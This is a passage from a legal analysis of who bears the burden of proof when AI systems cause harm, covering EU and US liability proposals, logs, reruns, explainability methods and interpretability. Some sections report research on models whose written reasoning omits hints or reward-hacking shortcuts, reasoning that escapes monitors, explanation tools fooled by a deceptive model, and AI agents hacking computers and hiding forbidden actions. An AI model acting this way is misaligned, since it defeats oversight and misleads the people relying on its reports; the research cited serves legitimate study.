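1. The claimant proved the defendant's fault, or the court presumed it after a refusal to disclose. The fault had to be a breach of a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
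2. It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the output or the system's failure to produce one.
3. The claimant proved that the output, or the missing output, had led to the damage.

Suppose the vendor's instructions required thin-slice scans, and the hospital sent thick ones to save time. The patient would have had to prove this and show that thick slices were reasonably likely to affect the result. She would also have had to prove that earlier treatment would have prevented the brain damage, which is an ordinary medical question. The court would then have presumed that the thick slices led to the missed bleed, without anyone having to explain how the model processed them.

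The Commission's proposal would not have helped a patient who could not show that the hospital had done anything wrong, unless the hospital disobeyed a disclosure order. The AI system's intrinsic opacity alone would never have created a presumption of fault.

#### Conditions for deployers

Under Article 4, a deployer of a high-risk system would meet the condition of fault if it ignored the instructions for use, failed to suspend the system when it should have, or fed the system input data that did not suit its purpose. The 2024 version expressly added a failure to monitor the system, which, like the other failings, is something a deployer controls.

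The list for developers was longer, covering training data, transparency, provision for human oversight, accuracy and security, and the correction of known problems. But a claimant could succeed against the developer of a high-risk system "only" by proving one of the listed failings. The paragraph on deployers does not contain that word, and the recitals confirm that a deployer could also be at fault for breaching other duties under EU or national law. A hospital that followed the vendor's manual could therefore still have been at fault for giving one exhausted doctor too many scans to read.

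In 2024 the Commission's officials raised the possibility of adding other failings, such as not giving human overseers enough training and authority, but took no position. Including training and authority would have been sensible, because an overseer without the power to stop the system cannot prevent an injury.

#### Exceptions

Three exceptions limited the presumption of causation:

- For high-risk systems, it did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link.
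- For other systems, it applied only if the court considered that link excessively difficult to prove.
- For people using AI privately, it applied only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so.

In all other cases the defendant could still rebut the presumption, in particular by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

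The exception for accessible evidence would have rewarded companies for keeping good logs, but only if the evidence was sufficient to prove the causal link. A hospital with perfect logs would still have faced the presumption if no expert could use them to connect the thick slices to the missed bleed. Exempting companies just for keeping complete logs would have defeated the purpose of the presumption, because even complete logs may leave a neural network's output unexplained.

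Article 5 would have required a review after five years to consider, among other things, whether operators of some systems should be liable without fault and carry insurance. The Commission treated the presumptions as a first stage and postponed the argument about strict liability.

### The withdrawal and the new debate

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Deployers in the EU therefore remain subject to 27 different national laws on fault.

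The European Parliament returned to the subject on 22 October 2026, and the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagreed. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the directive "a big mistake" and wanted it reinstated. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in a house, and that AI companies should be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI.

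Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, objected to the demand for more regulation. She replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules, parts of which are not yet in force. She had led Parliament's work on the amendment that postponed some of those rules.

The comparison with a phone charger is a good argument for holding developers liable for defective AI systems, as manufacturers are for exploding electronics. European product law now largely does this. The withdrawn directive mattered most for harms that product law excludes and for other claims, such as those against a careless deployer. An electrician who badly installs a sound charger would have been a better comparison for that deployer.

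Kokalari's argument also has a gap, because the AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI but does not give an injured patient a right to damages. Under the withdrawn directive, breaches of the Act would have helped such patients prove their claims. However, lawmakers have postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, so claimants under a revived directive would at first have few breaches to cite and would depend on duties in national law.

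### Proposals in the US Senate

American lawmakers have also been deciding whether to pursue the makers or the users of AI, mainly because AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, planned to introduce the AI Agent Accountability Act in response, after a hearing on 30 September.

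News reports differ slightly on the tests for liability in the US senators' bill on AI agents. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), AI firms would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. According to a Taiwanese report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack.

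According to the Taiwanese account, a claimant would find it considerably easier to win against a developer than against a deployer. This makes some sense, because a developer can test for hacking ability before release, whereas a company that rents an agent to book travel may not know that the agent can hack anything. But as reported, the bill changes what the claimant has to prove and leaves the burden of proof on the claimant. If an agent damaged a company's server, the company would still need the developer's test results to show what the developer should have known.

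At the hearing, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm pointed out that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. He suggested giving victims a right to sue both developers and deployers, with strict liability for serious physical injury or death from an AI-related cyber incident. Under strict liability, a victim would not have to prove fault but would still have to connect the injury to a particular agent. Most Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China.

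Other proposals focus on developers. A draft House bill from Democrat Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). That would put something like a burden of production on developers before any accident, but they would owe the proof to the government, not to an injured person. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), so it might displace California's rule about autonomy.

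#### The AI LEAD Act

The most detailed text on dividing liability is the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), or AI LEAD Act. It would let people sue developers under federal law for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product or a dangerous defect. The claimant would keep the burden of persuasion, but a court could infer a defect from the circumstances of an accident, as it can under the malfunction doctrine.

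A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. Otherwise the court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case on request, if the developer was a party, was within the court's reach and could pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could be liable in its place and could then try to recover the money, including its legal costs.

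This favors deployers. A hospital that carelessly ignored a run of wrong results would not have intentionally misused the system, so the patient could not hold it liable under the Act, though she might still have a claim under state law. The dismissal rule also removes the party that has the operating logs from the case. The patient could subpoena the logs, but the hospital would no longer have to answer for what was in them.

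Each of these bills will lapse unless the current Congress passes it before its term ends in early January 2027, although members can reintroduce any that lapse.

### Joint liability

Lawmakers could also make the deployer and the developer jointly liable. The injured person could then recover the full damages from either company, and the one that paid could recover a share from the other through a claim called recourse.

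On the earlier figures for the stroller accident, the family would now win, because the court would only have to decide whether either the supplier or the operator was responsible. The €12,000 in damages might then be split in proportion to the probability that each was responsible, 35% for the supplier and 25% for the operator, so the supplier would pay €7,000 and the operator €5,000.

One objection to joint liability is that either the developer or the deployer pays for something it did not do. In the case of the two hunters, the claimant had at least proved that both men were negligent. The best answer is that a developer and a deployer choose to do business with each other and can agree in advance how to divide losses, buy insurance and adjust the price, while the baby's family can do none of this. This reasoning does not apply to an unrelated company that happened to be nearby, so joint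 liability should extend only to companies in the same supply chain.

A deployer that compensates a victim may also struggle to recover the money from the vendor. Suppose the hospital pays the patient €2 million and then sues the vendor. The hospital has to prove what was wrong with a model it has never seen, and faces much the same opacity as the patient did. It has more money and better lawyers than the patient, but if it fails, it bears the whole loss for a defect that may have been the vendor's. Joint liability is therefore fair to deployers only if the disclosure rules and presumptions also apply to their claims against vendors.

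If the vendor has gone bankrupt, the patient can't collect damages from it, however strong the evidence. The AI LEAD Act puts that risk on the deployer. This seems right, because the hospital could have checked the vendor's finances and insurance before signing, while the patient had no say in choosing the vendor.

### Contracts that guarantee access to evidence

A hospital that expects to face a burden of proof can prepare for it when it buys the service. Its contract could require the vendor to:

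- put a version number on every result
- keep each retired version of the model for a fixed period
- run an old version again on the original scan if there is a claim
- give a court-appointed expert access to the relevant logs and test results.

With these terms, it would matter much less that the hospital never possesses the model. A court could also reasonably ask whether the hospital had tried to negotiate them. If it had not, the missing evidence would be partly its own fault. If it had asked and the vendor had refused, a presumption against the vendor would make more sense.

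Contracts can also put evidence out of reach, as Workday's standard contract did with its customers' applicant data. A small clinic that buys a large vendor's service usually has to accept the vendor's terms. Placing the burden of proof on that clinic would give it a strong reason to demand better terms but not the bargaining power to get them.

Legislation would therefore have to supply the clauses where customers cannot negotiate. The AI LEAD Act would ban contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit the developer's liability, but it would not require access to evidence. The EU's AI Act requires developers to tell deployers how to collect and interpret a high-risk system's logs, but it does not expressly entitle a hospital to have an old version of the model preserved.

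Preserving a version of a model need not be expensive. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing it would cost about $48 a year. Maintaining the software and hardware to run it would cost more, but the vendor could divide that expense among all the customers who had used it.

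## What a defendant could use to rebut the presumption

The main practical objection to shifting the burden of proof is that no deployer could meet it. If no engineer can explain why a model misread one scene, requiring the deployer to prove that the model worked properly looks like strict liability.

The objection applies to some presumptions but not others. One test is whether a careful defendant would win where a careless one would lose, since under strict liability both would be liable. A careful contractor running the cleaning robots can rebut a presumption that it neglected updates by producing its installation records. But if the court presumes that something inside the vision model was wrong, a careful supplier is no better off than a careless one, because neither can show what the parameters were doing. Whether a defendant can rebut a presumption therefore depends on what evidence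 survives the accident and whether it bears on fault, defect or causation.

### Logs

A good log of the stroller accident would contain the camera images, the distance measurements, the score of every possible obstacle, the software version and the commands to the wheels. It would mainly be evidence about causation. Suppose the log shows that the model gave the stroller a score of 0.55, and that the supplier's update had raised the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60. The old software would then have treated the stroller as an obstacle, which a court could establish without interpreting the model. In that case, the supplier's own log would help prove the case against it. If the score had been 0.30, the log would show that the update made no difference, because the old software would have discarded the stroller too.

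Frank Ramos, a Miami lawyer who advises manufacturers, discusses the limits of logs in an article for CLM, an association for people who handle insurance claims and lawsuits. He writes that after a self-driving car runs a red light, its engineers can reconstruct what the system did but cannot say why. The stroller log also would not show whether the supplier's engineers took care when they chose 0.60.

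Logs can also fail in more ordinary ways. A robot that stores only the objects it detected keeps no record of those it missed. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that a system may also pass information between its parts in a form people cannot read directly. The defendant has usually had sole control of the log since the accident, and after the Horizon scandal, a court has good reason to compare the log with independent evidence, such as footage from a shop's security camera.

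### Running the model again

If the supplier kept the old version of the model, an expert can feed it the recorded images and see whether it misses the stroller again. If it does, the cause probably lies in the model and the scene rather than in a temporary hardware fault or someone hacking the control units.

This works only if the expert can recreate the conditions. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that a recurrent model's output depends on its internal state as well as its current input, so the same image can produce different results at different moments. The expert would need the saved state, or the full sequence of sensor data that led up to the collision. A system that keeps learning after installation is even harder to recreate, because it has changed since the accident. The researchers expect safety rules to prohibit that kind of learning in machines that could injure people.

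Language models raise another problem, because vendors usually set them to generate text partly at random. Repeated runs therefore give a failure rate instead of a yes or no, but a rate can still rebut causation. Suppose a hospital rewrites the instructions that came with a vendor's triage assistant, and the assistant later tells a nurse that a patient with a heart attack can wait. An expert runs the recorded conversation 1,000 times with each set of instructions. The hospital's version produces 60 dangerous answers and the vendor's produces 50. The rewrite accounts for only about 10 of the 60, so there is about a 17% chance that it caused this answer. The hospital should win on causation even if it was careless. If the vendor's version had produced only 20 dangerous answers, the chance would be about 67% and the hospital should lose on that issue.

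The number of reruns also matters. Twenty reruns without a dangerous answer are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

None of this is possible if the vendor has retired and deleted the model. A correct answer from the newer version is weak evidence of how the old one behaved, since the vendor may have fixed the flaw in dispute. For a hospital that never had a copy, a presumption about the model's behaviour would work much like strict liability, unless the hospital could have required the vendor by contract to preserve old versions.

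### Changing one thing at a time

Reruns become more informative when the expert changes one part of the scene. Suppose the detection threshold is 0.60, and the stroller scores 0.90 in front of a plain banner, 0.63 in slightly brighter light, and 0.57 without the vandals' stickers. The robot would have detected the stroller without the banner's pattern or in better light. Removing the stickers would not have changed the outcome, so the maker can no longer blame the vandals.

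The maker may rely on the result that the robot would have stopped if the street had been a little brighter, but a court should probably give it little weight. The street was darker than that when the collision happened, and a robot that needs the extra light to stop for a stroller does not seem very safe.

The method has two weaknesses. An edited image may contain marks that no camera would produce, and the model may react to those. Rebuilding the scene with a real stroller avoids this but costs more. The results can also identify several causes, as they do here with the pattern and the light, and a court cannot determine from the experiment which of them a sound robot should have coped with.

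#### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The European Court of Justice has accepted this kind of evidence as an explanation in a different setting. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated check rated her a poor credit risk. EU data protection law gives people in her position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that the company had to explain, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

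A company can therefore probably satisfy the ruling without opening up the model, by varying the inputs and reporting how the output changes. If it claims the information is a trade secret, the company must disclose it to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

The ruling concerns a right to information and does not change the burden of proof in a damages claim. A company could adequately explain a bad decision, and its explanation could also be true but incomplete. A lender might correctly tell an applicant that another €300 of monthly income would have changed the answer, without mentioning that a different postcode would have done so too. In a discrimination dispute, the claimant's expert should therefore be able to choose some of the changes to test.

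### Error rates

A defendant will also want to show how rarely its system fails. Error rates bear on whether the product is defective and whether the deployer acted reasonably in buying it, but they are weak evidence of what caused a particular accident.

A fair comparison requires similar conditions. Suppose the robots hit three obstacles per million metres and sweepers with human drivers hit five. The lower rate suggests that the contractor had a good reason to buy robots, unless the robots work at night on empty streets and the drivers work during the day. In that case, the robots may hit fewer obstacles only because there is less to hit at night.

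Fleet figures are also weak evidence about rare situations. If the robots travel three million metres without a collision, a statistician can be 95% confident that the true collision rate is below about one per million metres. A fleet of 50 robots that each cover 10 kilometres a day would travel that distance in six days. But if only one metre in 10,000 involves a stroller in front of a patterned background, the fleet would need about 164 years to support the same conclusion about that situation. The supplier therefore has to stage the scene in a test, because years of safe operation alone don't show much about how the robots handle it.

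Even a system that has fewer collisions than human drivers on average can have a flaw that somebody should have fixed. For example, if the supplier could cheaply have combined the camera images with distance measurements, a low overall collision rate would not excuse its failure to do so.

### Records of testing and oversight

A defendant can best rebut a presumption of fault with records of what its people did. Ramos advises manufacturers to write down why they chose a neural network over a simpler model, which explanation methods they rejected, and the trade-off involved. He also wants qualified engineers to review the logs regularly and investigate any change in performance. Two years of monitoring data would give a company a strong defence, whereas it would have none if it had never checked the product after release.

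Ramos is advising defendants on how to win, but a careful company would do most of this anyway, which is why it can rebut a presumption of fault. A test report from before the accident is much better evidence than an analysis that the company's lawyers commissioned afterwards. Logs that nobody reviewed can hurt the company, because they may record a run of near misses that anyone could have seen.

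An oversight record such as a rota might show that a trained employee was watching the robots throughout the day. But if the control screen showed 30 robots in turn for four seconds each, the employee saw each one only once every two minutes. However, if the danger became visible only two seconds before the collision, even an employee watching that robot alone might have reacted too late. The contractor could then rebut the presumption that its supervision caused the injury, even if it had supervised badly.

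In *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives*, Grozdanovski objects that EU evidence rules concentrate on this kind of material. These rules let the parties find out whether a company complied with technical standards, but not why the system produced a harmful output. Grozdanovski argues that a fair trial requires both kinds of information, because litigants cannot properly contest a cause they do not understand.

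The objection seems too strong for a presumption of fault, because the dispute there is about the company's compliance and care. It is more persuasive for defect and causation, because a supplier might have perfect paperwork and still supply a dangerous robot.

### The stroller accident with a cooperative defendant

Fernández Llorca and colleagues think that if the defendant handed over everything, proof of the missed detection might amount to prima facie evidence, which supports a claim unless someone rebuts it. But that proof would establish only a correlation with the collision. It would not rule out that the stroller had rolled into the robot's path, and tracing a clear causal link from a specific input to the harmful output may be impossible.

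That is somewhat too pessimistic, at least for a robot with good logs and a saved model. The camera images and distance measurements should show whether the stroller moved. Rerunning the model with a changed scene can establish which features of the input affected its output. The expert would still not know why the model was so sensitive to a patterned background.

The table applies the evidence to six facts that a court might presume.

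| Presumed fact | Possible rebuttal | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor neglected its updates (fault) | Dated installation records that match the version in the log | Succeeds if the records are genuine |
| That neglect caused the collision (causation) | A rerun in which the updated software also misses the stroller | Succeeds if the sensor data are complete |
| The contractor supervised the robots badly (fault) | Rotas, alerts and response times | Depends on how many robots one person watched |
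| The supplier raised the threshold carelessly (fault) | Earlier tests with strollers in front of busy backgrounds | Succeeds if the tests were realistic and the results acceptable |
| The robot was defective (defect) | Staged tests and collision rates | Uncertain, because the court must decide how often a sound robot may miss a stroller |
| Something inside the model was wrong (defect) | An account of how the model computed the score | Fails at present |

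A defendant can contest the first five presumptions with ordinary evidence, although it may lose. The objection that nobody can meet the burden applies only to the last. A legislature that wants to avoid imposing strict liability in effect should leave that one out, unless interpretability research can supply the missing explanation.

### Explanations made after the fact

For years, the usual response to an opaque model was a post-hoc explanation. One popular method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of an input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple formula to the outputs. The formula indicates which factors mattered most.

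In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed that a dishonest company could exploit LIME's reliance on altered copies of a record to explain a decision. In one test, on the records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, they built a model that relied on race alone for real records. The altered copies look slightly unnatural, so the researchers trained a second model to recognise them and switch to a harmless rule. LIME then listed an irrelevant factor as the main reason for decisions that depended entirely on race. SHAP, a related method, was somewhat harder to fool.

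Explanation methods can mislead honest users too. Some methods for image models produce a heat map of the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained model's parameters with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned. Several methods still produced much the same maps, so those maps could not have depended on the model's training. A heat map of the stroller scene from such a method would be worthless as evidence, however convincing it looked to a judge.

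Different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same output. O'Shaughnessy (2023) reports in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* that data scientists have no reliable way to choose between these explanations and tend to prefer the one that matches their intuition. Each side in a lawsuit would likewise favor the explanation that helps its case.

American credit law requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons that accurately describe the factors they considered. LIME's formula is an approximate model, and according to O'Shaughnessy, the federal consumer finance regulator warned in 2022 that explanations from "approximate models" might not be accurate enough.

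O'Shaughnessy sees more use for these methods, drawing on Federal Reserve guidance to banks that treats any single test as rarely sufficient and recommends a variety. Courts also combine pieces of evidence that are inconclusive on their own. But agreement among several methods is persuasive only if they have different weaknesses, and many post-hoc methods rely on similar altered copies.

### What models write about their own reasoning

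Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to give a court something like a witness statement. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude's developer, tested how complete these accounts are. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

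In another experiment, they trained a model on tasks that contained a shortcut to a high score. The model learned to take the shortcut in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the tasks it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Written reasoning can therefore harm a defendant much more than it can help. If a recruitment model writes that it marked an applicant down for her age, that is strong evidence of age discrimination, whereas reasoning that never mentions her age is only weak evidence that age played no part. Suppose there was an even chance that age influenced the decision, and that the model discloses such an influence 25% of the time and never reports one falsely. If its reasoning doesn't mention age, the probability that age influenced the decision falls only from 50% to about 43%.

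Both models are now old, and the problem has probably grown since. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing down any working. The problems would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that earlier models had solved this way would take about six. Such a model can also reach a disputed decision without writing down its reasoning.

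AISI is concerned with oversight in general. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) includes in oversight the ability to understand what happened after an incident. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

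### Tracing a single output

Interpretability researchers try to avoid these problems by studying the model's internal activity directly. Circuit tracing is the most developed attempt to follow one output from start to finish. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers first trained a more readable stand-in for parts of the model. It has 30 million components called features, many of which correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or the idea of a capital city. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of the features that led to the answer and how those features affected one another. They then tested the graph on the original model by suppressing or adding features and checking whether the answer changed as the graph predicted.

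For example, the model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that it had first identified the state as Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and added features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This experiment is much better evidence than a heat map because it tested a prediction about the model that could have failed.

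The method has serious limits as courtroom evidence. It gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured a small part of what the model was doing. The stand-in model also does not fully match the original, so the researchers treat each graph as a hypothesis. An expert examining one disputed output could not choose an easier prompt, and would probably have nothing useful to report.

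Outside experts can use the method on some models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for applying it to open-weights models, whose parameters anyone can download. For a closed model, the claimant's expert would need the developer's cooperation or a court order.

### The argument over readable neurons

Circuit tracing uses a stand-in because researchers had mostly given up on interpreting a model's own neurons, the small units that compute its intermediate results. A single neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misinterpreted the evidence.

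Cammarata's results on image models matter most for the robot. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an older image-recognition network were easy to interpret. After Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the design, keeping the training data and network size the same, 99% to 100% were. For one large language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis.

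Other researchers have since found some support for it in language models:

- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, wrote short descriptions of neurons in one open model. Using only a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage or the passage was random text.
- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron adds the name John both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

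Some researchers doubt that this brings a full explanation much closer. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

The most relevant objection for a court is the number of neurons involved. Tigges and colleagues found that one model could do without 92% of its neuron activity at each step, with only a 2.9% rise in its prediction error. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), from a research group that publishes as inneratom-ai, applied the same limit on added error to 23 open models. In one family, the number of neurons needed to produce one word or word fragment rose from about 14,000 in the smallest version to about 286,000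 in the largest. A 500-fragment answer from the largest version would involve about 143 million neuron activations. Even if an expert could describe every neuron correctly, somebody would have to turn those descriptions into an account a judge could follow and the other side could check.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, which used to concentrate on breaking models down completely into understandable parts. One reason for the change is a growing need for forensic investigation, after AI systems attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Forensic investigation is closer to what a court needs, but here the developer is investigating its own model,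 with access that an injured person's expert would not have.

### Could any of this explain one output in court?

For most disputed outputs, an expert could not yet give a complete and tested account of how a large model produced them. Research into how these models work could still help in a lawsuit, because a civil court does not need certainty. If an expert identifies the internal features behind an output, predicts what the original model will do without them, and a test on that model confirms the prediction, a judge could reasonably find the expert's account more likely than not to be correct.

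The order of those steps matters because an expert who tries 50 analyses will probably find one that suits the client. Lindsey and colleagues guarded against part of this problem by fixing their labels before they measured the effects. A court could require experts to do the same, let the other side propose some of the tests, and ask how much of the output the expert's account leaves unexplained.

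Interpretability may be useful sooner for narrower questions. Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), compared the neurons of retrained language models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find behaviour that the retraining had introduced. The retrained models were test cases that researchers had deliberately altered, but a hospital that retrains a vendor's model might one day use such a comparison to show that its changes did not contribute to an error.

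A full explanation of the model's error would also not be enough to decide the case. Suppose an expert proved that neurons for posters had responded so strongly to the banner that they outweighed the neurons for wheels. The court would know how the model missed the stroller, but it would still need the test records and collision rates to decide whether reasonable tests would have revealed the weakness and whether a robot can have that weakness and still be sound.

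### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks companies should avoid the problem by using models that are understandable from the start. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), she argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it.

Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate when the data come in columns with a clear meaning, such as age, income or number of previous convictions. Fernández Llorca and colleagues, by contrast, treat the trade-off between readability and accuracy as well known. Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, the secret risk-scoring tool in the Wisconsin sentencing case. On data from Florida, three short rules predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did. They predict an arrest within two years for men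 aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three.

With such a model, a defendant can give the exact reason for any output, and a claimant can quickly see if someone entered the wrong age. The reason may still be a bad one, and a court could easily read the rules and object that treating young men more harshly than young women is unjustified. An opaque model would have hidden the basis for that objection.

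Rudin's case is strongest for decisions about credit, bail, benefits and perhaps the length of a hospital stay. It is weaker for the robot, which works from raw images. Rudin points to image models that compare parts of a picture with learned examples, so an expert could see which example the stroller resembled. But a neural network still makes the comparison, and it may rate two things as similar for reasons no person would recognise.

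Claimants have begun to argue that a system's inability to explain its decisions is itself a design defect, because the maker could have used a readable model. Ramos replies on behalf of defendants that a simple model that misses a tumour is not a reasonable alternative to a complex one that finds it. That is a good answer if the complex model finds more tumours, and the manufacturer should have the figures to show it.

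Rudin would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. As a milder alternative, she suggests requiring any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable models are at the same task. An insurer that already had this comparison could use it to show why it chose the opaque model. Otherwise, it would have to start the comparison after being sued, and might find that a short set of rules would have performed as well.

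## Effects on the incentive to build interpretable systems

A company can save money by using an AI system that nobody can interpret, because people injured by the system then find it harder to prove their claims. Shifting the burden of proof onto the company could remove that advantage and give companies a reason to build or buy interpretable systems. It could also make them pay for accidents that no defect caused, or encourage them to use systems that only appear interpretable.

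### What opacity is worth in court

Suppose a company's systems cause 100 accidents, each with €100,000 in damages, and 40 of the accidents involve a defect. If the company compensated every victim of a defect, it would pay €4 million.

Under the ordinary rule, the victims have to prove the defect. If they succeed in 10% of the 40 cases when the system is opaque and in 60% when it is readable, a company with an opaque system pays €0.4 million and a company with a readable one pays €2.4 million. Both pay for less harm than their defects cause, but the company with the opaque system pays €2 million less, so it would lose money by making its system readable even if the change itself were free.

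Suppose instead that the court presumes a defect whenever a system is opaque. The opaque company rebuts only 10 of the 100 claims, all involving sound systems, and pays €9 million for the other 90. All 40 victims of defects receive compensation, but €5 million goes to people whose accidents involved no defect. The readable company still faces the ordinary rule and pays €2.4 million. Opacity now costs a company €6.6 million instead of saving it €2 million.

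The result depends on how many of the 60 sound cases the opaque company can rebut.

| Sound cases rebutted | Total paid | Paid for defects | Paid where there was no defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €10 million | €4 million | €6 million |
| 10 | €9 million | €4 million | €5 million |
| 30 | €7 million | €4 million | €3 million |
| 50 | €5 million | €4 million | €1 million |
| 60 | €4 million | €4 million | €0 |

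Opacity no longer saves a company money in any row of the table. Even if a company with an opaque system rebutted the presumption in all 60 cases where its system was sound, it would pay €1.6 million more than the company with the readable system. To pay less, it would have to defeat at least 77 claims, including 17 where its system was defective. How much it overpays depends entirely on what evidence it can use to rebut the presumption.

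The shift also gives the opaque company a reason to prevent accidents. Suppose it could spend €1 million to eliminate half of the defective cases, which would avoid €2 million of harm. It would have no financial reason to do so under the ordinary rule, because it would save only €0.2 million in damages. Under the presumption it would save the full €2 million.

Requiring victims to show first that a defect was likely, as the EU Product Liability Directive does when proof is excessively difficult, can greatly reduce the overpayment. Suppose victims manage this in 30 of the 40 cases that involved a defect and 12 of the 60 that didn't, and the company rebuts two of those 12. It then pays €4 million, which happens to equal the harm its defects caused. Ten payments go to people whose accidents involved no defect, and ten victims of defects get nothing, but the company still saves no money by keeping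 its system opaque.

The same arithmetic applies to a deployer, with "fault" in place of "defect", but deployers seldom design their own systems. A hospital that expects to pay €6.6 million more with an opaque system should be willing to pay the vendor up to that much extra for a readable one, which would pass the incentive on to the developer. This works only if some vendor sells a readable system that does the job. No vendor yet sells a readable large neural network, and a single hospital's spending is unlikely to fund the research needed to build one.

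### Audits and deliberate obfuscation

Several economic models deal with parts of this problem, though none of them includes a presumption that opacity triggers. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, model a firm whose algorithm may break the law without the firm knowing. A regulator audits some firms and fines those it catches. The firm decides how explainable to make the algorithm and how hard to work at complying, so as to minimise

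C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) · m · η(x) · F

Here x is explainability, and C(x) is the cost of moving it away from its natural level. p is the probability that the firm complies, and Ψ is what the firm spends to achieve that probability. The last term is the expected fine, which is the probability of misconduct times the frequency of audits m, times the chance η(x) that an audit detects the misconduct, times the fine F.

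Explainability appears in all three terms. It makes the firm's own checks cheaper, but in the last term it can work against the firm by helping the auditor. Lambin and Raizonville find that a firm invests in explainability if doing so saves it a lot on compliance and helps the auditor only a little. Otherwise the firm makes its algorithm harder to understand than it would have been without regulation.

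An example with invented figures shows how strong the second effect can be. The fine is €10 million and the regulator audits half of all firms. An opaque algorithm breaks the law 20% of the time, and an audit detects this in one case out of five, so the expected fine is €0.2 million. If making the algorithm readable raises detection to four cases out of five, the expected fine becomes €0.8 million. The firm would have to cut its misconduct from 20% to 5% to bring the expected fine back to €0.2 million.

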